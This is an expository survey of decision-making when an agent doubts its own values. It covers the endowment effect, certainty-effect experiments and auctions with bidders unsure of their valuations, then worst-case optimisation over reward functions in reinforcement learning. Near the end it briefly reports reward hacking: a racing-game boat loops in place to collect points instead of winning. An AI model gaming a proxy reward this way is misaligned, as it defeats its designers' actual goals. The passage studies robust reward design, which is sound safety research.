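Suppose a person is unsure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2 to her. If she buys one for z dollars, she gains either 1 − z or 2 − z. The lower gain is 1 − z, so she pays at most $1. If she owns a mug and sells it for r dollars, she gains either r − 1 or r − 2. The lower gain is r − 2, so she asks for at least $2. At prices between $1 and $2 she neither buys nor sells, like the planner in Section 6 who refused both a project and its reverse.

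The same holds for any set W of candidate utility functions. Let WTP<sup>v</sup> be the most that someone certain of v would pay for a good, and WTA<sup>v</sup> the least they would accept for it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that the cautious person's prices are

$$\text{WTP}=\inf_{v\in W}\text{WTP}^v,\qquad \text{WTA}=\sup_{v\in W}\text{WTA}^v.$$

She accepts a trade only if it is not a loss under any candidate utility function. A purchase meets this condition when the price is at or below every candidate's buying price, and a sale when it is at or above every candidate's selling price. A maximin agent that sets the utility of the status quo to zero under every candidate applies the same condition, so it would have the same highest buying price and lowest selling price.

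This result doesn't guarantee an endowment effect, because the candidates might all treat losses as less important than gains. To isolate the role of caution, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues consider symmetric sets, in which every candidate that treats gains and losses differently has a mirror image that treats them the opposite way. The candidates' buying prices then cover the same range as their selling prices, so the cautious person never sells for less than she would pay. She asks for more than she would pay if the price differs between any two candidates.

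Doubt and loss aversion can also work together. Suppose every candidate utility function counts a loss λ times as much as a gain, the lowest valuation of the mug is $1, and the highest is γ times that. The buying price is then 1/λ dollars and the selling price is γλ dollars, so the selling price is γλ² times the buying price. With γ = 2 and λ = 0.8, the person buys at $1.25 and sells at $1.60. She shows an endowment effect even though she underweights losses. With λ = 0.6, the effect reverses.

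A person's buying and selling prices alone can't show whether the gap between them comes from uncertainty about the item's value or from loss aversion. Someone who is certain that a mug is worth $1.41, and who counts losses 1.41 times as much as gains, would also pay at most $1 for it and sell it for no less than about $2.

### When loss aversion follows

A bet with an equal chance of winning or losing $10 can distinguish these two people. The loss-averse person refuses it, while the person unsure how much she values mugs is indifferent, because the bet is worth zero under both of her utility functions. She therefore shows an endowment effect without being averse to losing money.

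Other doubts can make a cautious person refuse such bets. Suppose she is unsure how quickly additional money loses value to her as sums grow, and whether this happens faster for gains or for losses. One of her candidate utility functions values a gain of x at x<sup>0.25</sup> and a loss of x at −x<sup>0.5</sup>, and another swaps the exponents. For an even bet of $16, the first gives ½ · 2 − ½ · 4 = −1, equivalent to losing $1, and the second gives +1. Because she is cautious, she goes by the first and refuses the bet.

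A cautious person with a symmetric set of candidate utility functions never strictly wants an even bet to win or lose the same amount. She strictly refuses it exactly when some candidate weighs that gain and that loss differently. If she also knows that a mug is worth exactly $1 to her, whatever her doubts about curvature, she refuses the bet but shows no endowment effect for mugs. The model therefore allows people to refuse such bets without showing an endowment effect, and to show an endowment effect without refusing such bets.

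### Evidence from buying and selling prices

If loss aversion caused the endowment effect, people who refuse even bets should also show the largest gaps between buying and selling prices. Chapman and colleagues (2024), whose results Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report, tested for this link in four large representative samples. They measured both behaviors in several ways, using the same good, and applied several techniques to reduce measurement error. They found no positive relationship in any test, and a sizable share of people showed an endowment effect but were indifferent to even bets. Two earlier studies of narrower samples had found mild positive correlations. Ortoleva co-wrote both the Chapman study and the Cautious Utility model.

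This evidence counts against loss aversion as the main cause of the endowment effect. It gives less support to Cautious Utility, because that model is compatible with any correlation between the two habits, including none.

The model predicts larger gaps between selling and buying prices for goods people rarely trade, because people should be less sure what those goods are worth. Horowitz and McConnell's 2002 review of 45 studies found the highest ratios of selling to buying prices for public and non-market goods, lower ratios for ordinary private goods, and the lowest for forms of money. List found much smaller gaps among experienced traders for the goods they traded often. Loss aversion can explain this pattern only with the added assumption that losing an unfamiliar thing hurts more than losing a familiar one.

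Weaver and Frederick (2012) found that telling people a market price between the usual buying and selling prices narrowed the gap between the two, while telling them a very high or very low price widened it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues sketch how doubt could produce both results. Suppose the person who values a mug at $1 to $2 hears what others think it is worth, and is unsure whether to give their opinion a weight of 20% or 60%. If others say $1.50, her range narrows to $1.10–$1.90. If they say $6, it rises and widens to $2.00–$4.40, because she now doubts both her own valuation and theirs.

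Weaver and Frederick explain their results without assuming that people are unsure of their values. They suggest that people dislike bad deals and so won't pay more than the market price or accept less. Someone who is certain that a mug is worth $1.50 to her, and knows that shops charge $6, will pay at most $1.50 and ask for at least $6. If shops charge $1.50, both of her prices are $1.50. This theory predicts the same effect of information as Cautious Utility does.

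Some experiments also ask people to choose between receiving a mug and receiving money. The sum that makes them indifferent usually lies between their buying and selling prices, and is often very close to the buying price (Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022 working paper). The cautious person in the mug example would name $1, the same as her buying price. The loss-averse person with the same two prices would name $1.41, since neither option involves a loss.

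### The appeal of certainty

The pair of choices in Section 4 comes from an experiment that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. Of 95 subjects, 80% preferred A, a sure $3,000, to B, an 80% chance of $4,000. When both chances were divided by four, 65% preferred D, a 20% chance of $4,000, to C, a 25% chance of $3,000. More than half chose both A and D. The 2015 paper by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues gives the 65% as the share choosing C, but this must be a slip, since at most 35% could then have chosen both A and D.

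Cautious people can make these choices because doubt lowers the value of a gamble but not of a sure sum. Violations should therefore become less common when no option is certain. In Conlisk's 1989 experiment, about 50% of subjects violated expected utility when one option was certain. When he changed the options so that each gave some chance of every prize, the share fell to about 32%. Andreoni and Sprenger, in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility described choices well away from certainty but failed near it for about 40% of subjects.

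Certainty can't be the whole explanation, however. Kahneman and Tversky also found that 86% of subjects preferred a 90% chance of $3,000 to a 45% chance of $6,000, while 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of $6,000 to a 0.2% chance of $3,000. None of these options offers a sure sum. Cautious Utility allows this pattern. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in the paper that reported these results, explains it by assuming that people distort probabilities.

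The size of the prizes gives some evidence against the idea that people distort probabilities. Several experiments found fewer violations of independence with small sums than with large ones. If people distorted probabilities the same way regardless of the prizes, violations should be about as common with small sums. For the cautious agent in Section 4, the power function is the more risk-averse of its two possible utility functions for all sums below $1,000. That function alone determines the agent's choices in that range, so the agent violates independence only when larger sums are at stake.

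### A direct test of the axiom

Kahneman and Tversky's design favours the certainty effect, because when most subjects start by choosing the sure sum, most of the reversals an experimenter can observe are away from certainty. A test of negative certainty independence also needs many questions in which people prefer the gamble to the sure sum, since the axiom requires only that preference to persist when both options are mixed with a third lottery.

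Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, designed such a test. They spread 45 lotteries evenly over the possible ways of dividing probability among prizes of $10, $20 and $30. Subjects chose between a lottery and a sure $20. They also chose between versions of these two options that paid $10 with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75% and otherwise gave the original option. Each subject answered 68 questions in random order, including some in which a nearly certain $20 replaced the sure one, and was paid for one of them. Jain and Nielsen then repeated the test with other mixtures and prizes.

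| Sample, with a sure option | Subjects | Reversals after choosing the lottery | Reversals after choosing the sure sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, mixed with a sure $10 | 118 | 39% | 15% |
| Laboratory, mixed with equal chances of all three prizes | 147 | 37% | 14% |
| Online, with prizes of $0, $10 and $20 | 126 | 33% | 19% |
| Online repetition of the first test | 95 | 24% | 29% |

Negative certainty independence forbids the reversals in the third column and permits those in the fourth. In the first sample, two thirds of all violations of independence were forbidden reversals, and 81% of subjects made forbidden reversals at a higher rate than permitted ones. Only the online repetition showed more permitted than forbidden reversals, and even there, people who had chosen the lottery reversed their choice about a quarter of the time.

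Some reversals are surely mistakes. Mixing two options with the same lottery brings their expected utilities closer, so a careless subject is more likely to pick the wrong one. This could explain part of Kahneman and Tversky's result too. If all their subjects had the same expected-utility preference for A and made random errors, the share choosing D could approach one half but not exceed it. To reach 65% without a real violation of independence, a minority would have to prefer B much more strongly than the majority preferred A.

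Jain and Nielsen tried to separate mistakes from preferences by comparing questions in which similar majorities had favoured the lottery or the sure sum. Forbidden reversals were still more common. This check is imperfect, since the share of subjects who chose an option doesn't show how strongly any one of them preferred it. The small prizes could explain why the certainty effect was weak, since cautious people may behave like expected-utility maximisers when little is at stake, but they can't explain why the opposite effect was strong.

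A person who valued each gamble at her highest certainty equivalent could make the forbidden reversals. But if her set of utility functions were symmetric, she would also pay more for a mug than she would ask for it. If the same people show both the endowment effect and the reversed certainty effect, neither the cautious nor the incautious version of the symmetric model describes them. Jain and Nielsen didn't measure buying and selling prices, so we can't tell from their experiment how often the same people show both effects.

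### Choosing to randomise

Cautious people sometimes want to hedge. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a person with two utility functions for mugs and chocolate bars. Under one, a mug is worth $2 and a bar $1, and under the other, the values are swapped. She values either item at $1, the lower of its two possible values, but she values a fair coin flip between them at $1.50 because it is worth that much under both functions.

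Her choice changes if she already owns one of the items. She refuses to swap a mug for chocolate or chocolate for a mug, because each swap loses $1 under one candidate utility function. People in experiments often refuse both swaps. She would also refuse to swap her mug for the coin flip, because an even chance of ending up with chocolate loses 50 cents under the first function. The model therefore predicts that people choosing a gift will be more willing to randomise than people who already own one of the items.

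Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite several experiments, including one by Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in which people deliberately randomised between many kinds of options. Prospect theory predicts aversion to randomising if people distort probabilities pessimistically, and a preference for it only in certain cases if they overweight small probabilities. Evidence on mixtures of lotteries is less clear, because experiments that tested whether people are indifferent to mixing two equally good lotteries found both a preference for mixing and an aversion to it.

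Some of the evidence that people choose to randomise contradicts Cautious Utility. Feldman and Rehbeck (2020), and Agranov and Ortoleva in later work, found people who strictly preferred to randomise when one of the options was a sure sum of money. Suppose a person finds a lottery exactly as good as a sure sum x, and v is the utility function that gives the lottery its lowest certainty equivalent. Under v, the lottery and the sum have the same utility, so any mixture of them has that utility too. The mixture's lowest certainty equivalent therefore can't exceed x, and the person has no reason to randomise.

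### Where prospect theory does better, and worse

Prospect theory and Cautious Utility both describe people who show an endowment effect, refuse bets at even odds and favour certainty, but no person who behaves this way fits both theories. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that preferences can fit both prospect theory and Cautious Utility with a symmetric set of utility functions only if they satisfy expected utility. If the set is also finite and every function in it sometimes determines a choice, preferences that fit both theories show no endowment effect or loss aversion.

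Prospect theory explains choices about long shots better than the maximin model does. Many people pay more for a small chance of a large prize than it returns on average, but avoid risk when a gain is likely. With losses, they do the reverse. Prospect theory explains all four tendencies by assuming that people overweight small probabilities. The maximin model can't reproduce the whole pattern, because a cautious person pays more than the average return only if every one of her utility functions values the gamble above that amount. Some researchers think the taste for long shots comes partly from misunderstanding. In some experiments, it disappeared when people learned the odds by sampling results instead of reading a description.

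Kahneman and Tversky also found the opposite of the certainty effect for losses, a pattern that Cautious Utility rules out. A large replication by Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) did not confirm this finding, and most of its subjects made choices about losses that were consistent with expected utility.

Some choices between gambles that combine gains and losses conflict with prospect theory. Wu and Markle (2008) compared an even chance of winning $4,200 or losing $3,000 with a 75% chance of winning $3,000 and a 25% chance of losing $4,500. Most subjects preferred the second gamble's gains when they saw only the gains, and its losses when they saw only the losses, but they preferred the first gamble as a whole. Prospect theory adds the value of the gains to the value of the losses, so it can't explain this pattern. A cautious person can have these preferences, because the utility function that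 gives the lowest value for the whole gamble may differ from the one that gives the lowest value for either part.

### Why choices can't reveal doubt

Even if the model matched people's choices perfectly, that wouldn't show that doubt about their values causes those choices. Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion describes a person with one definite utility function u. She gives extra weight, 1 + β with β > 0, to results worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent, because they disappoint her. Her preferences satisfy negative certainty independence, so by the theorem in Section 4, some cautious person makes exactly the same choices.

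That cautious person's set can contain one function for each sum z, which counts shortfalls below z with the extra weight:

$$v_z(x)=\begin{cases}u(x)-u(z) & \text{if } x\ge z,\\ (1+\beta)\,\big(u(x)-u(z)\big) & \text{if } x<z.\end{cases}$$

For example, let u(x) = x and β = 1, and take a fair coin flip between $0 and $100. The disappointment-averse person values it at the sum c for which the possible gain, 100 − c, is twice the possible shortfall, c, so c is about $33. The cautious person gets the same answer from the function with z at about $33, while the function with z = 50 gives $37.50 and the one with z = 0 gives $50. The two people would make the same choices between any sums of money or lotteries, although only one of them is unsure of their own utility function.

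A direct preference for certainty is another possible cause. Of the theories Andreoni and Sprenger compared, the simplest that fitted their data was one in which people use one function to value sure sums and another to value gambles. Such people need not be unsure of their own utility function, and they can make choices that no cautious person would, such as preferring a sure $2 to a coin flip between $2 and $3.

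To find out whether people are unsure of their own utility function, researchers need other evidence, such as people's reports of how sure they are. Psychologists and economists who study imprecise perception assume that people find it hard to judge what things are worth, though their theories usually leave out caution. Without caution, imprecision makes prices noisy but gives buyers and sellers no reason to err in opposite directions.

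Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1994) found some relation between the imprecision of people's preferences and the endowment effect. When people had a range of plausible prices in mind, they tended to choose a buying price below the middle of the range and a selling price above it. Caution predicts this pattern, although a person who followed the maximin rule exactly would choose the ends of the range.

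Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues can allow for milder caution by moving every candidate utility function part of the way towards a central one. If a person thinks a mug is worth anything from $1 to $2 but goes only 40% of the way from $1.50 to each extreme, she buys at $1.30 and sells at $1.70. Someone with a narrower range, from $1.30 to $1.70, who always assumes the worst would name the same prices. So even when doubt causes the gap between buying and selling prices, the prices alone can't separate how unsure people are from how cautious they are.

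## What happens in auctions when bidders do not know their own valuations?

The cautious buyer in Section 8 would pay no more for a mug than the least it might be worth to her. In an auction, whether she gets the mug and what she pays also depend on other people's bids. *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2015) studies auctions in which each bidder knows only a set of valuations that contains her own. A valuation gives the money value of each thing she might receive, and her utility is the value of what she receives minus the price she pays.

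A bidder who does not know its own valuation might have hired several experts who disagree, trusting only that one of them is right. If an expert gives a probability distribution instead of a figure, a risk-neutral bidder can replace the distribution with its average. Chiesa and colleagues measure uncertainty by δ, the largest gap between the highest and lowest values that any single bidder might place on a copy of the good. This gap can be wide, as in an example from *Knightian Auctions* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2018), where a firm bids for an exclusive 25-year licence to make solar panels without knowing how far its research will cut its costs.

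The candidate valuations are all in money, and each assigns zero to losing without paying, so the scale problems in Section 3 don't arise. *Mechanism Design for Locating a Facility under Partial Information* (2019) points out that the results below don't carry over to problems without payments.

### The Vickrey auction

In a Vickrey auction of one good, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder knows that the good is worth 70 to her. Bidding 80 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 70 and 80, in which case she wins but pays more than the good is worth. If she bids 60, the result changes only when the highest rival bid is between 60 and 70, and she misses out on a profit. Bidding 70 is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other bid whatever her rivals do.

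With m identical copies for sale, each bidder reports a value for her first copy, her second and so on, each no higher than the one before. The seller awards the bidders one copy for each of the m highest reported values. Each winner pays what her copies would have been worth to the other bidders, according to their reports. Truthful reporting is again a dominant strategy.

In a second-price auction, the truthful bid is best under any belief about rivals, as *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) notes. A bidder who doubts her own valuation still has a problem, because she doesn't know which bid is truthful. In other auctions, doubts about rivals matter too. *Optimal auctions with ambiguity* (Bose, Ozdenoren and Pape, 2006) studies bidders who apply Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule because they are unsure how rivals' valuations are distributed, and Kasberger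 and Woodward (2025) study bidders who know only that rival bids obey the rules.

### How a maximin bidder bids

A maximin bidder who thinks a single good might be worth 4, 7 or 21 to her bids 4. Her worst case whenever she wins is the lowest valuation, so she acts exactly like someone who knows the good is worth 4, and bidding 4 is her dominant strategy.

When an auction sells several copies of a good, the worst case for each copy can come from a different valuation. Chiesa and colleagues consider a two-copy auction and a bidder with two candidate valuations. Under one, her first copy is worth 78 and her second 60. Under the other, they are worth 80 and 50.

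| Copies received | Value under (78, 60) | Value under (80, 50) | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 80 | 78 |
| 2 | 138 | 130 | 130 |

Her worst-case value rises by 78 with the first copy and by 52 with the second. She therefore ranks all sure outcomes as someone with the exact valuation (78, 52) would, and Chiesa and colleagues conclude that reporting (78, 52) is dominant. This valuation isn't one of her candidates or an average of them, since the only average with 78 for the first copy has 60 for the second.

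The conclusion holds only if she doesn't randomise. Suppose her rivals' bids make the second copy cost 52, and ignore the price of the first. Her worst-case utility is 78 whether she takes one copy or two. If she instead takes the second copy with probability 20%, her expected utility is 79.6 under both candidates. She can do this by reporting 60 for the second copy with probability 20% and 50 otherwise. Against these rivals, this random report does better in the worst case than reporting (78, 52). With a single good, randomising never helps, because the lowest valuation is the worst one for every lottery.

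### Bidders who can't rank their bids

Chiesa and colleagues regard maximin preferences as defensible, but their theorems concern bidders with incomplete preferences, like those in Section 2. For such a bidder, one bid dominates another if it is at least as good under every candidate valuation and every set of rival bids, and better in at least one case. She avoids dominated bids but may choose any other bid. Chiesa and colleagues don't assume Bewley's inertia, so she has no default bid.

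If a bidder thinks the good might be worth 4, 7 or 21, she has no dominant bid. Bidding 4 dominates bidding 3, because a good won at a price between 3 and 4 is always worth more than she pays. Bidding 21 dominates bidding 22, because a good won at a price between 21 and 22 is always worth less than she pays. Every bid from 4 to 21 is undominated, even 9, which isn't one of the possible values. Raising a bid of 9 to 12 would hurt her if the price were 10 and the good were worth 4, and lowering it to 7 would hurt her if the price were 8 and the good were worth 21.

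Chiesa and colleagues prove that, for m copies too, a report is undominated exactly when each of its values lies between the lowest and highest value the bidder might place on that copy. Suppose three copies might be worth 100–110, 95–105 and 90–100, in that order. Reporting 113, 98 and 80 is dominated, since moving the first value down to 110 and the last up to 90 gives a better report. In the two-copy example, the maximin report of 78 and 52 is one of many undominated reports, since the first value can be anything from 78 to 80 and the second anything from 50 to 60.

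### Why no auction with dominant strategies works well

A seller might hope to restore dominant strategies by letting bidders report whole sets of values. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this fails when the possible sets overlap. Take an auction of one good in which reporting one's true set is always dominant, and fix the rivals' reports. Let f and t be a bidder's chance of winning and expected payment if she reports that the good is worth 0 to 2, and let f′ and t′ be the same quantities if she reports 1 to 3. The values 1 and 2 belong to both sets. At these values, each report must be at least as good as the other, so they are equally good:

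$$f-t=f'-t',\qquad 2f-t=2f'-t'.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives f = f′, so t = t′. The same argument applies to the sets 1–3 and 2–4, and so on up the scale. The bidder's chance of winning is therefore the same whether she reports 0–2 or 1,000–1,002.

This makes the auction very inefficient. Economists measure efficiency by social welfare, the total true value of the goods to the people who receive them. If ten bidders all report 0–2, at least one of them has at most a 10% chance of winning. If her set were 1,000–1,002, her chance would still be at most 10%. Expected welfare would then be at most 102, while giving her the good would produce at least 1,000. An auction can avoid this if the possible sets are far enough apart, but a seller can rarely count on that.

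### How much the Vickrey auction can lose

The Vickrey auction does much better, although its bidders no longer have a dominant strategy. Chiesa and colleagues prove that if nobody makes a dominated bid, welfare falls short of the maximum by at most 2mδ. Each of the m copies can add up to 2δ to the loss, because it may go to someone who bid up to δ more than it is worth to her instead of to someone who bid up to δ less than it is worth to him.

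The loss can be this large. Suppose each copy is worth either 90 or 100 to one bidder and either 100 or 110 to another. Both bid 100, and the tie-breaking rule gives everything to the first. If the true values are 90 and 110, the auction loses 20 per copy, which is 2δ. The loss is small when δ is small relative to the value of the goods. If ten copies are each worth a million dollars, give or take $100, it is at most $4,000. (Chiesa and colleagues give $2,000, which treats the $200 range as $100 wide.)

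No other auction can do much better in the worst case. For any auction with finitely many strategies, Chiesa and colleagues find cases with undominated strategies in which the expected loss comes as close as one likes to

$$2m\delta\Big(1-\frac1n\Big),$$

where n is the number of bidders. The proof uses two sets of values, one almost δ above the other, that barely overlap. Start with an undominated strategy for a bidder with the higher set. If it is dominated for a bidder with the lower set, replace it with an undominated strategy that dominates it, then do the same for the higher set, and so on. At the values the sets share, no replacement lowers the bidder's utility. That utility has an upper limit, so the changes eventually become negligible. Two strategies that give almost the same utility at two different values must also give almost the same chances of winning, as in the equations above.

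Bidders with the two sets may therefore behave almost identically. When they do, some bidder expects to receive at most about m/n copies. Suppose she has the higher set and her true value is the highest in it, while everyone else has the lower set and the lowest value in it. Then each copy she misses costs nearly 2δ.

*Knightian Auctions* studies the sale of a single good and measures each bidder's uncertainty in proportion to her value. If each bidder knows her value to within 50% either way, the second-price auction guarantees only about a ninth of the maximum welfare, and no deterministic auction guarantees noticeably more. Chiesa and colleagues design a randomised auction that guarantees five ninths with two bidders and a third with four, provided the seller knows how unsure the bidders are. With two bidders this unsure, even giving the good to one of them at random guarantees half the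 maximum on average, which is more than the second-price auction guarantees.

### Auctions of bundles

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the Vickrey auction to several different goods. Each bidder reports a value for every bundle of goods, the seller chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each bidder pays the loss her presence causes the others. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for bidders who know their valuations. For bidders who don't, *Knightian Analysis of the VCG Mechanism in Unrestricted Combinatorial Auctions* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2014) proves that the welfare loss from undominated bids can grow exponentially with the number of goods.

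A bidder who is unsure of her valuations can have undominated bids far outside the range of possible values. Suppose there are two goods, A and B, and she thinks that A, B and the pair are each worth between 95 and 105. She could bid 100 for A, 110 for B and 120 for the pair. Her rivals' bids might leave her a choice between A for nothing and B for 9. If B is worth 105 and A only 95, she should take B, but she would miss it if she had bid less than 9 more for B than for A. The same reasoning supports bidding 10 more for the pair than for B. She also can't safely lower all three bids together, because she might then lose A at a price below its true value.

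Each additional bundle can add another δ to the loss, and m goods form 2<sup>m</sup> − 1 bundles. With two bidders, the loss can be at least (2<sup>m</sup> − 3)δ, which is 10,210 for ten goods and a δ of 10. In one such case, the winner takes all ten goods, which are worth at most 25 to her and at least 10,235 to her rival.

The danger arises when bidders compare bundles. *Knightian Robustness of Single-Parameter Domains* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2014) instead considers problems in which a single number describes each person's valuation, such as whether to provide a public good. In these problems, undominated reports stay within the range of candidate values, and the VCG mechanism loses at most 2nδ when n people decide on a public good.

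The loss also depends on how bidders choose among their undominated bids. *Knightian Robustness from Regret Minimization* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2014) studies bidders who minimise their largest possible regret, the gap between what a bid earns and what the best bid would have earned. For a single good, such a bidder bids the midpoint of her range. For bundles, her bids may fall slightly outside the range. If bidders don't randomise, the VCG mechanism loses at most 2δ times the number of bidders or the number of goods, whichever is smaller.

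### What maximin bidding does to efficiency

Maximin bidders lose less still. Suppose they report their worst-case values without randomising. Let θ<sub>i</sub> be bidder i's true valuation and w<sub>i</sub> her worst-case valuation, let A be the allocation the auction chooses, and let B be the best allocation under the true valuations. Then

$$\sum_i\theta_i(A)\;\ge\;\sum_i w_i(A)\;\ge\;\sum_i w_i(B).$$

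Bidders report their worst-case values, which are never above their true values, and the auction maximises the reported total. The loss in total value is therefore at most the amount by which the bidders who should have won underestimated what they would have received.

| Problem | Loss with undominated bids | Loss with maximin bids |
|---|---|---|
| m identical copies | At most 2mδ | At most mδ |
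| Bundles of m goods, n bidders | Can reach (2<sup>m</sup> − 3)δ or more | At most δ times the smaller of m and n |
| Public good, n people | At most 2nδ | At most nδ |

These smaller losses fall mainly on the bidders who are least sure of their values. Suppose an established firm knows that a licence is worth $60 million to it, while a newcomer with untried technology knows only that the licence is worth $50–100 million to it. Under maximin, the firm bids $60 million and the newcomer bids $50 million. The firm wins and pays $50 million, even though most of the newcomer's range is above $60 million. If the licence is worth $100 million to the newcomer, giving it to the firm loses $40 million of value. If each bidder bid the midpoint of its range instead, the newcomer would bid $75 million and win.

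If both bidders were equally unsure, caution would lower both bids by the same amount below their midpoints, and the one with the higher midpoint would still win. With a public good, equal uncertainty can change the outcome. Suppose a park costs $9,000 and is worth $80–120 to each of 100 households. Their maximin reports add up to $8,000, so the town doesn't build it, although the midpoints add up to $10,000.

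The newcomer could try to learn its true value before bidding. Rasmusen (2006) discusses models in which bidders pay for such information, and efficiency can improve because likely winners are willing to pay more for it. If the newcomer thought every value from $50 million to $100 million equally likely and expected the firm to bid $60 million, it would pay up to $1 million to learn its true value. A maximin newcomer would pay nothing, because in its worst case the licence is worth $50 million, and learning this wouldn't change its bid. Maximin bidders in any second-price auction of one good would likewise pay nothing to learn their values, so those who are uncertain would remain so.

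Low bids don't prove that a bidder doubts her own values. *On Risk Aversion in Auctions* (2026) shows that when winning is riskier than losing, greater risk aversion also lowers bids in a second-price auction, even if each bidder knows her own utility function.

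## What happens when machines maximise the worst case over reward functions?

A designer who is unsure what a machine should pursue must still give it a goal. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns from experience which actions bring high rewards, the goal is a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. A set of candidate reward functions therefore serves as a utility set (Section 5).

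Designers often write reward functions that don't capture what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) cites a boat in a racing game that looped in place to collect points instead of winning the race. The designers had specified points as a proxy for the true reward they had in mind, which was winning. Researchers call it reward hacking when a machine raises its proxy reward at the expense of the true one. A maximin designer would train the machine to do well under every reward function she might have meant.

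### Learning from a bad driver

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, studied an apprentice that watches an expert but sees no rewards. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the absence of collisions. The apprentice doesn't know the weights, only that none is negative and that they sum to 1. Let μ(π) list the discounted feature totals that policy π collects on average, and let μ<sub>E</sub> list the expert's. The apprentice solves

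$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w}\;\big[w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big].$$

This is status quo normalisation, with each policy's value measured relative to the expert's. An apprentice that copies the expert is guaranteed a score of zero, and it can guarantee a higher score whenever some policy beats the expert on every feature.

Their algorithm starts with equal weights on all the features. In each round, an ordinary planner finds the best policy for the current weights, and the algorithm shifts weight away from the features on which that policy did well compared with the expert. At the end, the apprentice picks one of these policies at random and follows it. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. If the apprentice doesn't know how actions affect the world, it can estimate their effects from the expert's behaviour and assume that any move the expert rarely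 made leads to a dead end.

Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm on a simulated three-lane road. They compared it with an earlier method by Abbeel and Ng, which matches the expert's feature totals.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Matching the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Maximin, with the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
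| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Matching the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Maximin, with the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Maximin, with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The maximin apprentice did better than both experts because its candidates all agree that speed is good and collisions are bad. If the designers don't know whether a feature is good or bad, they can add its negative to the list. If they do this for every feature, the apprentice can avoid a loss under every candidate only by matching the expert's totals, so it goes back to imitating the expert.

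The apprentice with no expert drives safely partly because of how the features are scaled. Avoiding collisions and staying on the road each score 1/2, and the three speeds score 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Safe driving therefore has a worst case of 1/2 per step even at the lowest speed, and driving faster can't raise it. If the speeds had scored 0, 1/4 and 1/2, safe driving at medium speed would have had a worst case of 1/4. The apprentice could then have raised its worst case by sometimes driving fast and accepting a few collisions.

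*Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) gives another algorithm that approaches the maximin value by solving a series of ordinary planning problems. The guaranteed bound on its shortfall is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build the set of possible reward functions from the one the designer wrote. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she doesn't mention it. Reward functions that differ only in how they score lava produce the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot can't infer from her omission whether lava is bad.

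To formalise this, suppose that Alice tends to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in training. If the robot collects feature totals φ̃ when it pursues her proxy there, the probability that she would write this proxy when her true weights are w is proportional to

$$\exp\big(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi\big),$$

where a higher β means a more reliable designer. With a prior over w, Bayes's rule gives a probability distribution over the true weights. The robot draws a sample of weights from this distribution and chooses the path with the best worst case over the sample.

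A reward function's probability affects whether it enters the sample, but the robot ignores that probability when it chooses an action. A reward function with a probability of 5% has a 40% chance of appearing among 10 samples and a 99% chance among 100. Drawing more samples therefore makes the robot more cautious, even though its beliefs are the same.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways of taking the minimum. The robot can find the worst reward function for the whole path or separately for each step, which makes it more cautious. The separate minimum worked much better in their tests. They suggest that this is because each kind of terrain then needs to be penalised by only one reward function in the sample, whereas a minimum over the whole path needs a single function that penalises them all. With the separate minimum, however, a gain at one step can no longer offset a loss at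 another under the same reward function, as it could in Section 5.

The researchers also had to choose a zero point for the candidate reward functions. If the starting position is worth zero under every candidate, an uncertain robot stays where it is. If the average feature values from training are worth zero, it tries to find a path like those it saw in training. The second choice worked best in these tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

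The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot entered lava. When it could identify each terrain directly, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava that a robot pursuing the literal proxy would cross. In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 noisy measurements of each square. The cautious robot still did well when Alice's reward was a linear function of these measurements. All methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier with labels only for dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

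A robot that maximises the worst case avoids anything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask its designer questions. A later paper, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), compares paths chosen by the worst of 100 sampled rewards with paths chosen by subtracting a penalty for variance.

### Trading the worst case against the average

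Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that planning for the worst reward function makes machines too timid. A cleaning robot might avoid a red patch of floor in case it is lava, and a self-driving car might never merge onto a busy motorway. They also start from a probability distribution over reward functions, but they maximise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(\pi,R)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\rho(\pi,R)\big].$$

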